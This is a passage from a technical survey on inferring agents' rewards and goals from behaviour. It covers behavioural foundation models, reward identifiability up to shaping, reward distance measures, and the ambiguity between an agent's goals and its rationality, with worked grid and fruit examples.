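Goal tracking yields no reward function because z keeps changing, but this also lets it imitate behaviour that no fixed reward would explain. When the demonstration was a sequence of yoga poses, goal tracking scored 49.5 and Goal-TD3 scored 50.8, while the other ways of choosing z did not apply. However, goal tracking has no goals to follow once the recording ends.

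Pirotta and colleagues evaluated only the policies, and only in the environments where the exploration took place. Their results therefore do not show how accurate the reward r_z is or whether it would transfer to other environments.

### Blurred rewards

Because d is much smaller than the number of states, B has to leave out some information. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) explain in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* that training keeps the broadest patterns in how the environment moves from state to state, so the reward loses spatial detail. They call this reward blurring.

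Suppose two neighbouring cells each make up 1 per cent of the data and have the same B, because an agent that can reach one can easily reach the other. A fruit worth 1 in the first cell, a fruit worth 1 in the second, or a fruit worth 0.5 in each would all give z = 0.01B. In all three cases, z represents a reward of 0.5 in both cells. If the reward is 1 in the first cell and −1 in the second, the two contributions cancel and z is zero. An observer therefore cannot infer some goals from z, however clearly the agent acts on them.

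Cetin and colleagues let later features depend on what earlier ones have found. They split z into four or eight blocks and compute them in order:

z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)], z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)], and so on.

In the example, z₁ shows that the reward lies somewhere in the two cells. B₂ can then specialise in that part of the grid, taking the value 1 in the first cell and −1 in the second. A fruit in the first cell gives z₂ = 0.01, and one in the second gives z₂ = −0.01. Cetin and colleagues prove that two blocks are enough, in principle, to represent any way of encoding rewards as task vectors.

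These auto-regressive features improved a robot arm's score at reaching given positions by a moderate 15 per cent. They helped most on tasks that needed precision or differed greatly from the behaviour in the data. A second change, training the policy to prefer the better recorded actions, often raised scores from near zero to a satisfactory level. On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data, a single model with both changes matched agents trained separately for each task. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the limits of B were not the main obstacle in the environments they tested.

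### Searching for a better policy afterwards

A model may contain a good policy for a task even when the formula for z gives a worse one. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) searches for the better policy by letting the agent practise the new task briefly. The search changes only z, which has at most hundreds of entries, and keeps the millions of parameters in the policy network fixed.

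Their first algorithm, ReLA, splits the action value into two parts:

Q for r = F(s, a, z) · z_r + Q for the remainder, r − φ · z_r,

where z_r is the task vector that the formula gives for r. In the example of the two cells, the true rewards are 1 and 0, the blurred ones are 0.5 and 0.5, and the remainder is 0.5 and −0.5. The model already supplies the first part, so ReLA trains a small network on the remainder and moves z towards higher total values.

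The second algorithm, LoLA, tries several task vectors near the current one, z, from the same starting state. It runs each for a few steps, adds the model's estimate of later reward to the reward collected, and moves z towards the vectors that score higher than the others. Like FILTER, LoLA must be able to restart from chosen states.

Sikchi and colleagues tested the algorithms with four kinds of pre-trained model on 64 tasks, 45 of them for a simulated humanoid. Performance rose by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes, and LoLA avoided the initial drop that often occurs when researchers fine-tune a trained policy.

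Both algorithms need the true reward during practice, but an observer of another agent does not have it. The observer could practise on an inferred reward, but this would only make its policy better at pursuing the inferred goal, even if that goal was wrong.

### When the dynamics change

F predicts where actions lead in the environment that produced the data. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) show in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that adding data from other environments does not by itself make F adaptable.

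Suppose a goal lies behind two doors, only one of which is open. The open door leads to the goal in three steps, which gives a discounted visit of 0.81, and the closed door leads nowhere. If each door was open in half of the recordings, F predicts 0.405 for both. The agent then has no reason to prefer either door, even though only one leads to the goal.

Bobrin and colleagues add a network that takes a short exploratory recording without rewards and summarises the current dynamics as a vector h. Their first method, Belief-FB, gives h to F as an extra input. Their second, Rotation-FB, also draws the practice vectors z from a region around h, so that different dynamics correspond to different parts of the space of task vectors.

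They trained on 30 layouts of a four-room grid and of a maze, and on 16 wind directions for the robot ant. In a fourth environment, Scene, they varied the friction. The table gives scores under dynamics absent from training.

| Method | Four rooms | Maze | Ant in wind | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward model | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| Same, with a label for each training environment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
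| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The labelled model scored 0.90 in the four-room layouts it had trained on, so it had learned each layout separately and could not generalise. The two new methods can generalise, but they need data from many versions of the environment, and Belief-FB's scores rose until it had data from about 25. Bobrin and colleagues specified the tasks as rewards, so these tests do not measure how well an observer could infer z from a demonstration under new dynamics.

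Agrawal and colleagues' method, RBFM-Light, starts from demonstrations and needs exploration data from only one environment. It leaves the model unchanged and chooses z more cautiously. Ordinary cloning minimises the average difference between the policy's actions and the expert's. Changed dynamics could make some states more common, so RBFM-Light minimises this average under the worst such shift.

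Suppose a demonstration has four equally common states. One task vector gives errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and another gives 0.22 in every state. Cloning selects the first because its average error is lower, at 0.2. If a shift can move a quarter of the probability to the worst state, the first vector's average error rises to 0.3 while the second's stays at 0.22, so the cautious method selects the second. A stricter version, RBFM-Heavy, allows only shifts that some change in the transitions could cause.

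They tested both on 12 tasks for three simulated robots, with four demonstrations per task. The changes included up to 35 per cent more gravity, double the body mass and stiffer joints. RBFM-Heavy generally kept the highest returns as the changes grew, followed by RBFM-Light and then ordinary cloning of z. Inference took 10 minutes for RBFM-Heavy, 5 minutes for RBFM-Light and 1 minute for ordinary cloning, while two cautious methods that train from scratch for each task took 5 hours 23 minutes and 6 hours 10 minutes. However, the expert demonstrations came from a pre-trained behaviour foundation model, which probably made them easier for such models to imitate.

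A cautious z makes the policy more reliable but does not describe the agent's goal any better. In the example, the method chose the vector that explained the demonstration less well. An observer that wants to know the agent's goal should keep the vector that best explains the demonstration, and handle the new dynamics by training a new policy on that vector's reward.

### What the preparation costs

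Agrawal and colleagues pre-trained for a million steps, which took about 14 hours on one graphics processor. Each task then takes one minute, so from the third task onwards the total computation is less than that of methods that train anew for every task. These figures exclude collecting the exploration data. Pirotta and colleagues used 5,000 recorded runs for each robot and 10,000 for the maze. Agrawal and colleagues found that results were erratic with 100,000 transitions and became consistent only at a million. A simulator can easily generate that much data, but a physical robot would fall many times while collecting it.

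BASIS, by contrast, needs a few well-chosen tasks, and its features describe what those tasks reward. A forward-backward model has no such tasks to guide it, and its features describe where an agent can go. If the colour of a fruit hardly affects movement, a small B may drop it, even though the fruit gatherer cares about colour. The model's task vectors are also random, so they don't reflect which goals are common. Pirotta and colleagues did not compare their methods with BASIS, so it is unclear how much accuracy an observer loses without designed tasks.

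In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) point out that pre-training without rewards may need data with good coverage, or may optimise something poorly related to later tasks. Their model still learns without rewards, but it trains in a simulator, and its training steers its policies towards recordings of behaviour that have no goal labels. The resulting model moved a simulated humanoid in a human-like way and was competitive with methods trained for each task.

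## Which rewards cannot be told apart, and what past experience changes

IRL methods usually report one reward, although many others would explain the recorded behaviour equally well. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes all of these rewards for an agent that follows the soft Bellman equations. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, as if from unlimited demonstrations, so more recordings of the same kind would not rule out any of the remaining rewards.

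### All the rewards that fit

In the soft Bellman equations, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Combining the two gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy, the discount and the transitions, but not V, the value the agent places on each state. Any V will do. Pick an arbitrary number for each state and compute r from the formula. Then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s), and its soft maximum is

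log Σₐ exp(log π(a | s) + V(s)) = V(s) + log Σₐ π(a | s) = V(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. The arbitrary V therefore solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward. These equations have only one solution, so an agent with this reward would follow exactly the policy π.

On the fruit grid, with 200 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 800 numbers. Three action probabilities in each state determine the fourth, so the policy supplies only 600 independent numbers. The other 200 are the values of V, which can be chosen freely.

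If two rewards fit the same policy, subtracting one formula from the other leaves h(s) − γE[h(s′)], where h is the difference between their values of V. A difference of this form is called potential shaping. Shaping is therefore the only change to the reward that does not affect the behaviour of such an agent. Adding a constant c to every reward is shaping with h = c/(1 − γ).

An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less about its reward. Cao and colleagues note that an observer could explain the agent's behavior by giving the chosen action any positive reward and every other action zero.

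### One agent, two explanations

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In A, the action "go" leads to B and "stay" leads back to A. Both actions in B lead to A. The agent chooses "go" 80 per cent of the time in A and chooses each action half the time in B. The table shows the formula applied with two choices of V.

| | "Go" reward: V = 0 in both states | "B" reward: V = 0 in A and 10 in B |
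|---|---|---|
| Going from A | log 0.8 = −0.22 | log 0.8 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.22 |
| Staying in A | log 0.2 = −1.61 | log 0.2 = −1.61 |
| Either action in B | log 0.5 = −0.69 | log 0.5 + 10 = 9.31 |

An agent with the "go" reward behaves identically to an agent with the "B" reward, although the first likes going and the second dislikes it but goes to reach B.

Suppose the destinations in A are swapped, so that "go" leads back to A and "stay" leads to B. With the "go" reward, V is still zero everywhere and the agent still chooses "go" 80 per cent of the time. With the "B" reward, the agent can now reach B without the unpleasant step. The value of A rises to about 38.9, the Q-value of "stay" exceeds that of "go" by 13.1, and the agent chooses "go" about 2 times in a million. Even a small error in V changes the prediction, since the reward obtained by setting V(B) to 1 instead of 10 predicts "go"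 37 per cent of the time after the swap.

The prediction fails because the observer assigned the penalty of 9 to the action "go". If it had assigned the penalty to arriving in B, the penalty would have moved with B, and the prediction would have stayed at 80 per cent. This kind of shaping, which depends on the state the agent actually reaches, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. But in the original environment "go" always leads to B, so the observer cannot tell from the recordings whether the penalty belongs to "go" or to arriving in B.

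As long as the environment stays the same, the ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, as with CoPT-AIL's starting reward. Starting from A, always going earns about 11.6 more than always staying under either reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this to compare policies without choosing a reward. They use log π instead, which is the formula with V = 0. They can also compute how much the agent would gain by adapting to a shorter list of options, but they warn that such comparisons generally fail if the transitions or the discount change.

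### Scale and unvisited states

The formula assumes the observer knows how noisily the agent chooses. If the agent weights its entropy bonus by λ, the first term becomes λ log π(a | s). Doubling every reward and λ together leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has strong preferences and chooses erratically or has weak preferences and chooses consistently. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting λ to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

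The formula also needs π(a | s) in every state. If the agent can never reach a room, its rewards there could be anything. If it can reach the room but rarely does, the observer has only a rough estimate of π, and the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. Estimating a rare action's probability as 0.002 when it is really 0.001 raises the inferred reward by log 2 ≈ 0.69, the same amount as estimating 0.8 when it is really 0.4. Recordings of other agents can help if those agents visited the room and their goals are related. Recordings from the same environment do not help distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, however many agents they cover.

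### What known features settle

An observer with past experience may already know the features φ and need only the preference vector w. Suppose w and w + v both explain the agent's policy. Their rewards differ by φ(s, a) · v, and two rewards fit the same policy exactly when their difference is a shaping term. The observer therefore cannot distinguish w from w + v if and only if some function h satisfies

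φ(s, a) · v = h(s) − γE[h(s′)] for every state and action.

This condition is hard to satisfy when there are few features. On the fruit grid, v has three entries, one per colour, and φ · v is zero for every step that picks no fruit. An agent can step back and forth between two empty cells, s and s′, so h(s) = γh(s′) and h(s′) = γh(s). Then h(s) = γ²h(s), so h is zero in both cells. If h is zero both before and after a step that picks a red fruit, the red entry of v must be zero, and the same goes for the other colours. With enough data and a known noise level, the observer can therefore determine all three weights, including their overall level.

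In the fruit bowl example, the same three features did not determine the level of the rewards, because every choice there picks exactly one fruit. Whether the level can be determined therefore depends on the environment as well as the features.

Even sensible features can leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose the features in the example with A and B are a constant, one for going from A and one for being in B. The "go" reward then has weights of 1.39 on going and 0.92 on B, while the "B" reward has −7.61 and 10.92. The difference, −9 and 10, is exactly the shaping term from before. An observer that had practised both "go" and "reach B" tasks would know what each feature meant but could not tell which weights this agent had. It would have to rely on a prior, for instance that weights as large as 10 are rare.

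*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an economic example in which knowing the reward's features makes it possible to determine the reward. A firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. The model has 400 states, and observing the firm's policy at two levels of volatility does not determine its reward. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. Under this assumption, the same two policies determined the weights exactly, as 1, 1 and −1.

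How quickly demonstrations determine a weight depends on how much that weight affects behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures this effect by the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move in a given direction. It proves that the squared error in the weights, multiplied by this curvature, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. In the bowl, the loss has zero curvature when all three weights move together, so the guarantee does not limit the error in that direction.

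### Features learned from choices and from rewards

So far we have assumed that φ is given. If an observer learns φ from demonstrations alone, as in inverse temporal-difference learning (ITD), the shaping ambiguity also applies to the features. Filos and colleagues prove this in two steps.

The cloning loss determines the Q-values of agent k only up to the form Q_k(s, a)/ν + F_k(s), where ν is the agent's noise level and F_k(s) is an arbitrary number for each state. The consistency loss turns these Q-values into the reward

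φ(s, a) · w_k = r_k(s, a)/ν + F_k(s) − γF_k(s′).

This is the agent's true reward, rescaled and shaped, provided that its choices include no entropy bonus.

Observing more agents doesn't rule out shaping. If a set of features explains every agent's behaviour, adding a shaping term hᵢ(s) − γE[hᵢ(s′)] to each feature i gives another set that explains it equally well. Agent k's reward changes by the sum of these terms weighted by w_k, which is itself a shaping term, so the agent's predicted behaviour stays the same. Even the behaviour of a thousand agents in one environment could fit features that assign the penalty for reaching B to the action "go".

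Rewards that the observer receives itself remove this freedom. If it earns 1 for every step in B and nothing for going, φ · w must equal those rewards, and adding a shaping term would break the match. Filos and colleagues say that such rewards "ground" the features, and BASIS relies on the same effect. The rewards fix what the features mean only for the goals the observer has practised and the states it has visited. The new agent's weights can still be ambiguous, as they were with "go" and "B".

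### Goals the features cannot express

Restricting the features can remove the ambiguity entirely and still give the wrong answer. Suppose the observer of A and B assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Going and staying must then have the same reward, so

log 0.8 + V(A) − 0.9V(B) = log 0.2 + V(A) − 0.9V(A).

This fixes V(B) − V(A) at (log 4)/0.9 ≈ 1.54. Up to a constant, the only reward that fits is −1.61 in A and 0.85 in B. It reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly in the original environment, so no number of recordings from there could distinguish it from the "go" reward. But after the swap it predicts that the agent will go only 20 per cent of the time, because staying now leads to B, whereas an agent with the "go" reward would go 80 per cent of the time.

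An observer can sometimes tell that no state-only reward fits the agent's behavior. If the agent preferred one action in B by 60 to 40, although both lead to A, no reward that depends only on the state could explain it. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a set of linear equations that has a solution only when some state-only reward fits. An observer who ignores the misfit and fits the weights gets the best approximation the features allow. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee also covers this case, so more data bring the observer closer to that approximation, which may be far from the truth.

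Even when the true reward depends only on the state, recovering it requires the environment's states to be suitably connected. Two states count as linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, the observer can determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links join all the states. AIRL's guarantee requires the states to be sufficiently connected, and this result makes that requirement precise.

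An agent that must move one square at every step on a chessboard fails this test, because it alternates between black and white squares. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1.11 from that of every white square does not change its behaviour. Allowing the agent to stand still would link the two colours.

The forward-backward models in the previous section also express rewards through features of the state alone. This restriction avoids much of the shaping ambiguity but carries the same risk.

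Reusing old policies for a goal that the features capture only roughly also has a cost. Filos and colleagues extend the bound on generalised policy improvement to include the reward error δ, the largest amount by which φ · w misses the true reward. It adds

2/(1 − γ) × (2δ + δ/(1 − γ))

to the possible loss of return. With γ = 0.9 this is 240δ, so features that miss the reward by 0.01 could cost up to 2.4. This is a worst case, but no amount of data reduces it while the features stay the same.

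### A fairer measure of reward error

Squared error counts shaping as a mistake. The "go" and "B" rewards differ by −9, 0, 10 and 10 over the four combinations of state and action, so their mean squared difference is about 70. A reversed version of the "go" reward, which gives −1.61 for going and −0.22 for staying, would make an agent go only 20 per cent of the time, yet its squared error against the original is just 0.96. The reward errors reported for BASIS could also mix real mistakes with harmless shaping.

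Joar Skalse and colleagues (2023) proposed a family of distances, called STARC, that avoids this. One version works as follows:

1. Choose a reference policy, such as picking actions at random.
2. For each reward, compute the advantage of every action, Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V are the ordinary values under the reference policy.
3. Divide each list of advantages by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares.
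4. Take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

Shaping shifts Q(s, a) and V(s) by the same amount, so step 2 removes it. Step 3 removes the scale. If the agent is indifferent to everything, the list is all zeros and step 3 leaves it unchanged. The result ranges from 0, for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, to 2, for exact opposites.

The "go" and "B" rewards both give advantages of 0.76 for going, −0.76 for staying and zero in B. The reversed reward gives −0.62 for going and 0.62 for staying.

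| Compared with the "go" reward | Squared error | STARC distance | Predicted share of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B" reward | 70 | 0 | 80% |
| Reversed reward | 0.96 | 2 | 20% |

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one of the rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent's policy averages zero in every state when the reference policy picks the actions. The advantages in step 2 are that reward, which is why they work as a standard form.

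A STARC distance is specific to one set of transitions. After the destinations in A are swapped, the distance between the "go" and "B" rewards rises from 0 to 2. To check whether a reward will transfer, a researcher should therefore compute the distance with the new environment's transitions. EPIC, an earlier distance, doesn't use the transitions. It removes only shaping that is harmless in every environment, so the EPIC distance between the "go" and "B" rewards is above 0 even before the swap.

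### Observing the agent under other conditions

Watching the agent again after the swap would immediately separate the "go" and "B" rewards. In general, each environment gives its own formula for the same reward, and the two must agree:

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

Each state and action gives one linear equation, and the unknowns are the values V₁ and V₂ of each state. One degree of freedom, the added constant, always remains. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine everything else, but their condition was hard to check. Rolland and colleagues replaced it with a condition on the rank, which is the number of independent equations. The observer can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For the two states A and B, the required rank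 is 3, and the original and swapped environments together reach it.

Observing two agents with the same reward but different known discounts can also be enough to identify the reward, even in one environment. The less patient agent gives less weight to later rewards, so comparing the two separates immediate rewards from later ones. In the example with A and B, observing an agent with a discount of 0.5 alongside one with 0.9 would distinguish the possible rewards. On a grid with 100 states, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant either by changing the discount or by changing the share of moves that went astray from 20 to 40 per cent.

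Cao and colleagues show that a known deadline can have a similar effect. On the last step before it, an agent with the "go" reward still goes 80 per cent of the time. An agent with the "B" reward goes only about once in 2,000 times, because going would lower its immediate reward and the deadline would arrive before it could collect the benefit. In this example, watching the last two steps determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the observer knows what the agent gains at the deadline and the agent's reward does not change over time.

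These tests are harder to apply to real data because an observer usually has to estimate the transitions, and a tiny error can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the equations, which measures how far they are from losing another independent equation, to exceed about 2.5 times the error in the transitions when there are four actions and discounts of at most 0.9. Two environments that differ only slightly may pass the test when the transitions are known exactly but fail it when they are estimated.

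Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that observers can never fully determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, an agent may love sunshine, but it gets the same amount whatever it does, so observers cannot infer this preference from its choices.

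For many purposes, the observer doesn't need the full reward, as long as every reward that fits the observed environments gives the right policy in the new one. Rolland and colleagues show that this holds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of rewards. In a windy grid with 400 states, the reward was never fully identifiable, but experts under four different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern. In the investment model without known features, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but policies observed at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict the firm's behaviour at 0.6.

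Demonstrations from several environments can reduce ambiguity about the reward if the agents share a reward or the observer knows how their rewards are related. More demonstrations from one environment can only make the estimate of the policy more precise.

### Assuming something about the reward

An observer who cannot change the agent's circumstances can instead make an assumption about the reward. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for declining an offer. If staying in A and one of the actions in B are both worth zero, the formula gives V(A) ≈ 16.1 and V(B) ≈ 15.2, and going is worth about 2.21. Van der Laan and colleagues let the observer fix an average reward over several actions instead, and suggest that this average could come from separate data with recorded rewards. A small amount of past experience that includes the agent's own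 rewards could thus replace an arbitrary convention, provided the experience covers every state.

Other assumptions concern the reward's overall form. They are especially useful when goals change over time, because V is then unconstrained at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study two such assumptions in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*.

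Shehab and colleagues use a sparsity prior, which assumes that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the recording and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain all the behaviour in it. It then marks a change and starts a new interval. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes, and that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

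They tested it on a five-by-five grid over 50 time steps, during which the reward changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. With estimated policies, it found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 from a million and all five from eight million. When data are scarce, the method therefore finds too few changes. The theorem assumes that the policy is known, and the amount of data needed here shows that a handful of demonstrations falls far short of meeting that assumption.

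Under their rank prior, the rewards at all times are weighted sums of a few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. If each column of a matrix holds the reward at one time step, the rank of the matrix is the number of features, so the method looks for a low-rank matrix that fits the policy. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values, a standard substitute.

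In the tests, the agent's interest in its home and in a source of water varied over time, and the method recovered both features. The researchers then trained policies on the recovered rewards in grids with new barriers or sticky cells, and scored how well these policies predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. The scores came within 0.002 of those from the true reward with new barriers, and within 0.022 with sticky cells. The better of two earlier methods fell short by 0.074 and 0.056 respectively. All the methods learned from the exact policy in this test.

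The rank prior resembles the assumption behind BASIS and ITD that a few shared features describe many goals. With the rank prior, the variety in goals comes from one agent changing its goals over time, rather than from other tasks or other agents as in BASIS and ITD. Neither prior guarantees that the true reward is recovered. If an agent's goals did change at every step, the inferred goals would change less than the true ones.

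### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can also report the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. Most work on these sets assumes an optimal demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε on how much return they lose compared with the best policy. The observer keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their own limit.

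Suppose two people pick from a bowl of red, orange and green fruit. The rewards for the three colors are nonnegative and add up to 1. One person always picks red and loses at most 0.1, and the other always picks orange and loses at most 0.3.

| Rewards for red, orange and green | Loss from taking red | Loss from taking orange | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | No |
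| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The person who takes orange may never make the best choice, but taking it still shows that orange cannot be nearly worthless. When choices have later consequences, the same test becomes a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve for problems of moderate size.

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's ε is less than the share of discounted time they spend on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20 per cent of their discounted time on new pairs, ε has to be below 0.2/50 = 0.004. This is a strict limit, although the rewards are also small on this scale because they add up to 1 over the whole environment.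 The set can also shrink when ε does not meet this condition.

The researchers also bound how much return a truly optimal policy could seem to lose under any reward left in the set. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators spends its time in nearly the same way as the optimal policy and their declared losses are small. Another result does not require a near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrators fall short in different enough ways to rule out every seriously wrong reward. The researchers construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error, however small this bound becomes.

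As the last row of the table shows, no upper limit on losses can exclude the constant reward that troubled Ng and Russell, so Kim and colleagues still need an extra criterion to select an informative reward from the set. The declared losses must also be correct. If the person who takes orange loses 0.4 but someone declares 0.3, the observer discards the true reward, and further demonstrations cannot bring it back.

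## Inferring goals when the agent's rationality is unknown

Kim and colleagues' method allows for imperfect demonstrators, but someone has to specify how imperfect each one is. The other methods also assume a link from goals to actions, such as the exponential rule. An observer that doesn't know this link has to use one record of behaviour to infer both what the agent wants and how well the agent pursues it.

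*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its rationality. The paper describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the observed policy.

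Suppose an agent always takes the red fruit from a bowl with one red and one green fruit. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for red | Reward for green |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the fruit with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the fruit with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Habit: takes red whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

An assistant should offer more red fruit to the rational agent and take red fruit away from the anti-rational one. Neither action benefits the agent with the habit.

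Watching the agent in other environments reduced the ambiguities in the previous section, but it doesn't help here, because an agent that minimises −R behaves exactly like one that maximises R in every environment. The habit planner also fits the observed policy whatever the reward is, so the policy rules out no reward. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the largest possible loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, always choosing red for the agent could lose 2, and choosing each colour half the time could still lose 1.

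### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument has five steps:

1. Any pair that fits also yields the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy.
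2. A short program can turn the policy into a habit planner with zero reward. Another can turn it into a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore among the shortest that fit.
4. A realistic pair contains more information than the policy, because it also specifies how far each action falls short of what the person wants.
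5. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the realistic pair takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity hardly separates a person's goal from its opposite.

Step 4 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human judgement. For example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of such effects. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and one person's judgements may change with the order of the questions. The policy doesn't determine which of these judgements to adopt.

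As an invented example, suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the realistic planner 800 and the realistic reward 700. The realistic pair then takes 1,500 bits. If turning the policy into a habit takes another 20 bits, the habit pair takes 1,020. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so it makes the habit pair 2⁴⁸⁰ times as probable as the realistic pair.

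#### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language the realistic pair could be the single symbol "0". They therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign are short. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

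Suppose a language has the realistic human planner built in, so that naming it takes 10 bits instead of 800. The realistic pair then takes 710 bits. The policy also becomes shorter, since "apply this planner to this reward" describes it in perhaps 715 bits, and the habit pair takes 735. The realistic pair is 25 bits shorter than the habit pair, which favors it by odds of about 34 million to 1. This is consistent with step 3, because the habit pair is still within a few bits of the shortest. But a few bits can determine which pair is favored, and the designer of this language had to know how people plan before observing anyone.

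The same applies to reversed goals. If "take the largest" is a basic command in the chosen language and "take the smallest" needs 10 more bits, simplicity favours the rational reading by 1,024 to 1. A language with "take the smallest" as the basic command favours the anti-rational reading.

#### Possible ways out

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a habit is quick to run. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could divide the states into two groups, explain the agent's behavior in one by habit and in the other by a reward for whatever it does, and so split the complexity between planner and reward as required.

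Looking inside the agent is more promising. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the stronger hand. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to know what each part of her reasoning represents, which is hard to work out from a human brain.

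The remaining option is to assume something about planners or rewards that observation cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and hope that a few simple ones would let an observer infer the rest from data. Assuming that the agent scores well on its own reward excludes the anti-rational pair but not the habit pair, since an agent whose reward is always zero can't do badly. To exclude both, the observer has to assume that the planner would also score well on other rewards.

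### Walking past a café

Suppose someone likes a café but walks past it one morning. An observer who doesn't know this person likes it might consider three explanations. In each, the effort of going in, mostly from queueing, has a value of −1, and walking on has a value of 0.

- **Dislike.** Breakfast there is worth only 0.8 to them, so going in is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.
- **False belief.** Breakfast is worth 2, but they are 80 per cent sure that the café is shut, and a wasted trip to the door costs 0.5. Going in is worth 0.2 × (2 − 1) − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2.
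- **Lapse of will.** Breakfast is worth 2, but it comes after the queue, and in the moment they give anything later only 0.4 of its proper weight. Going in is worth 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2.

Under the exponential rule, all three give a 45 per cent chance of the person going in, so seeing the person walk past does not change the odds between them. The table shows the chance under two further conditions.

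| | Dislike | False belief | Lapse of will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the café, as first observed | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Passing the café after seeing that it is open | 45% | 73% | 45% |
| Making a binding choice the night before, knowing it will be open | 45% | 73% | 60% |

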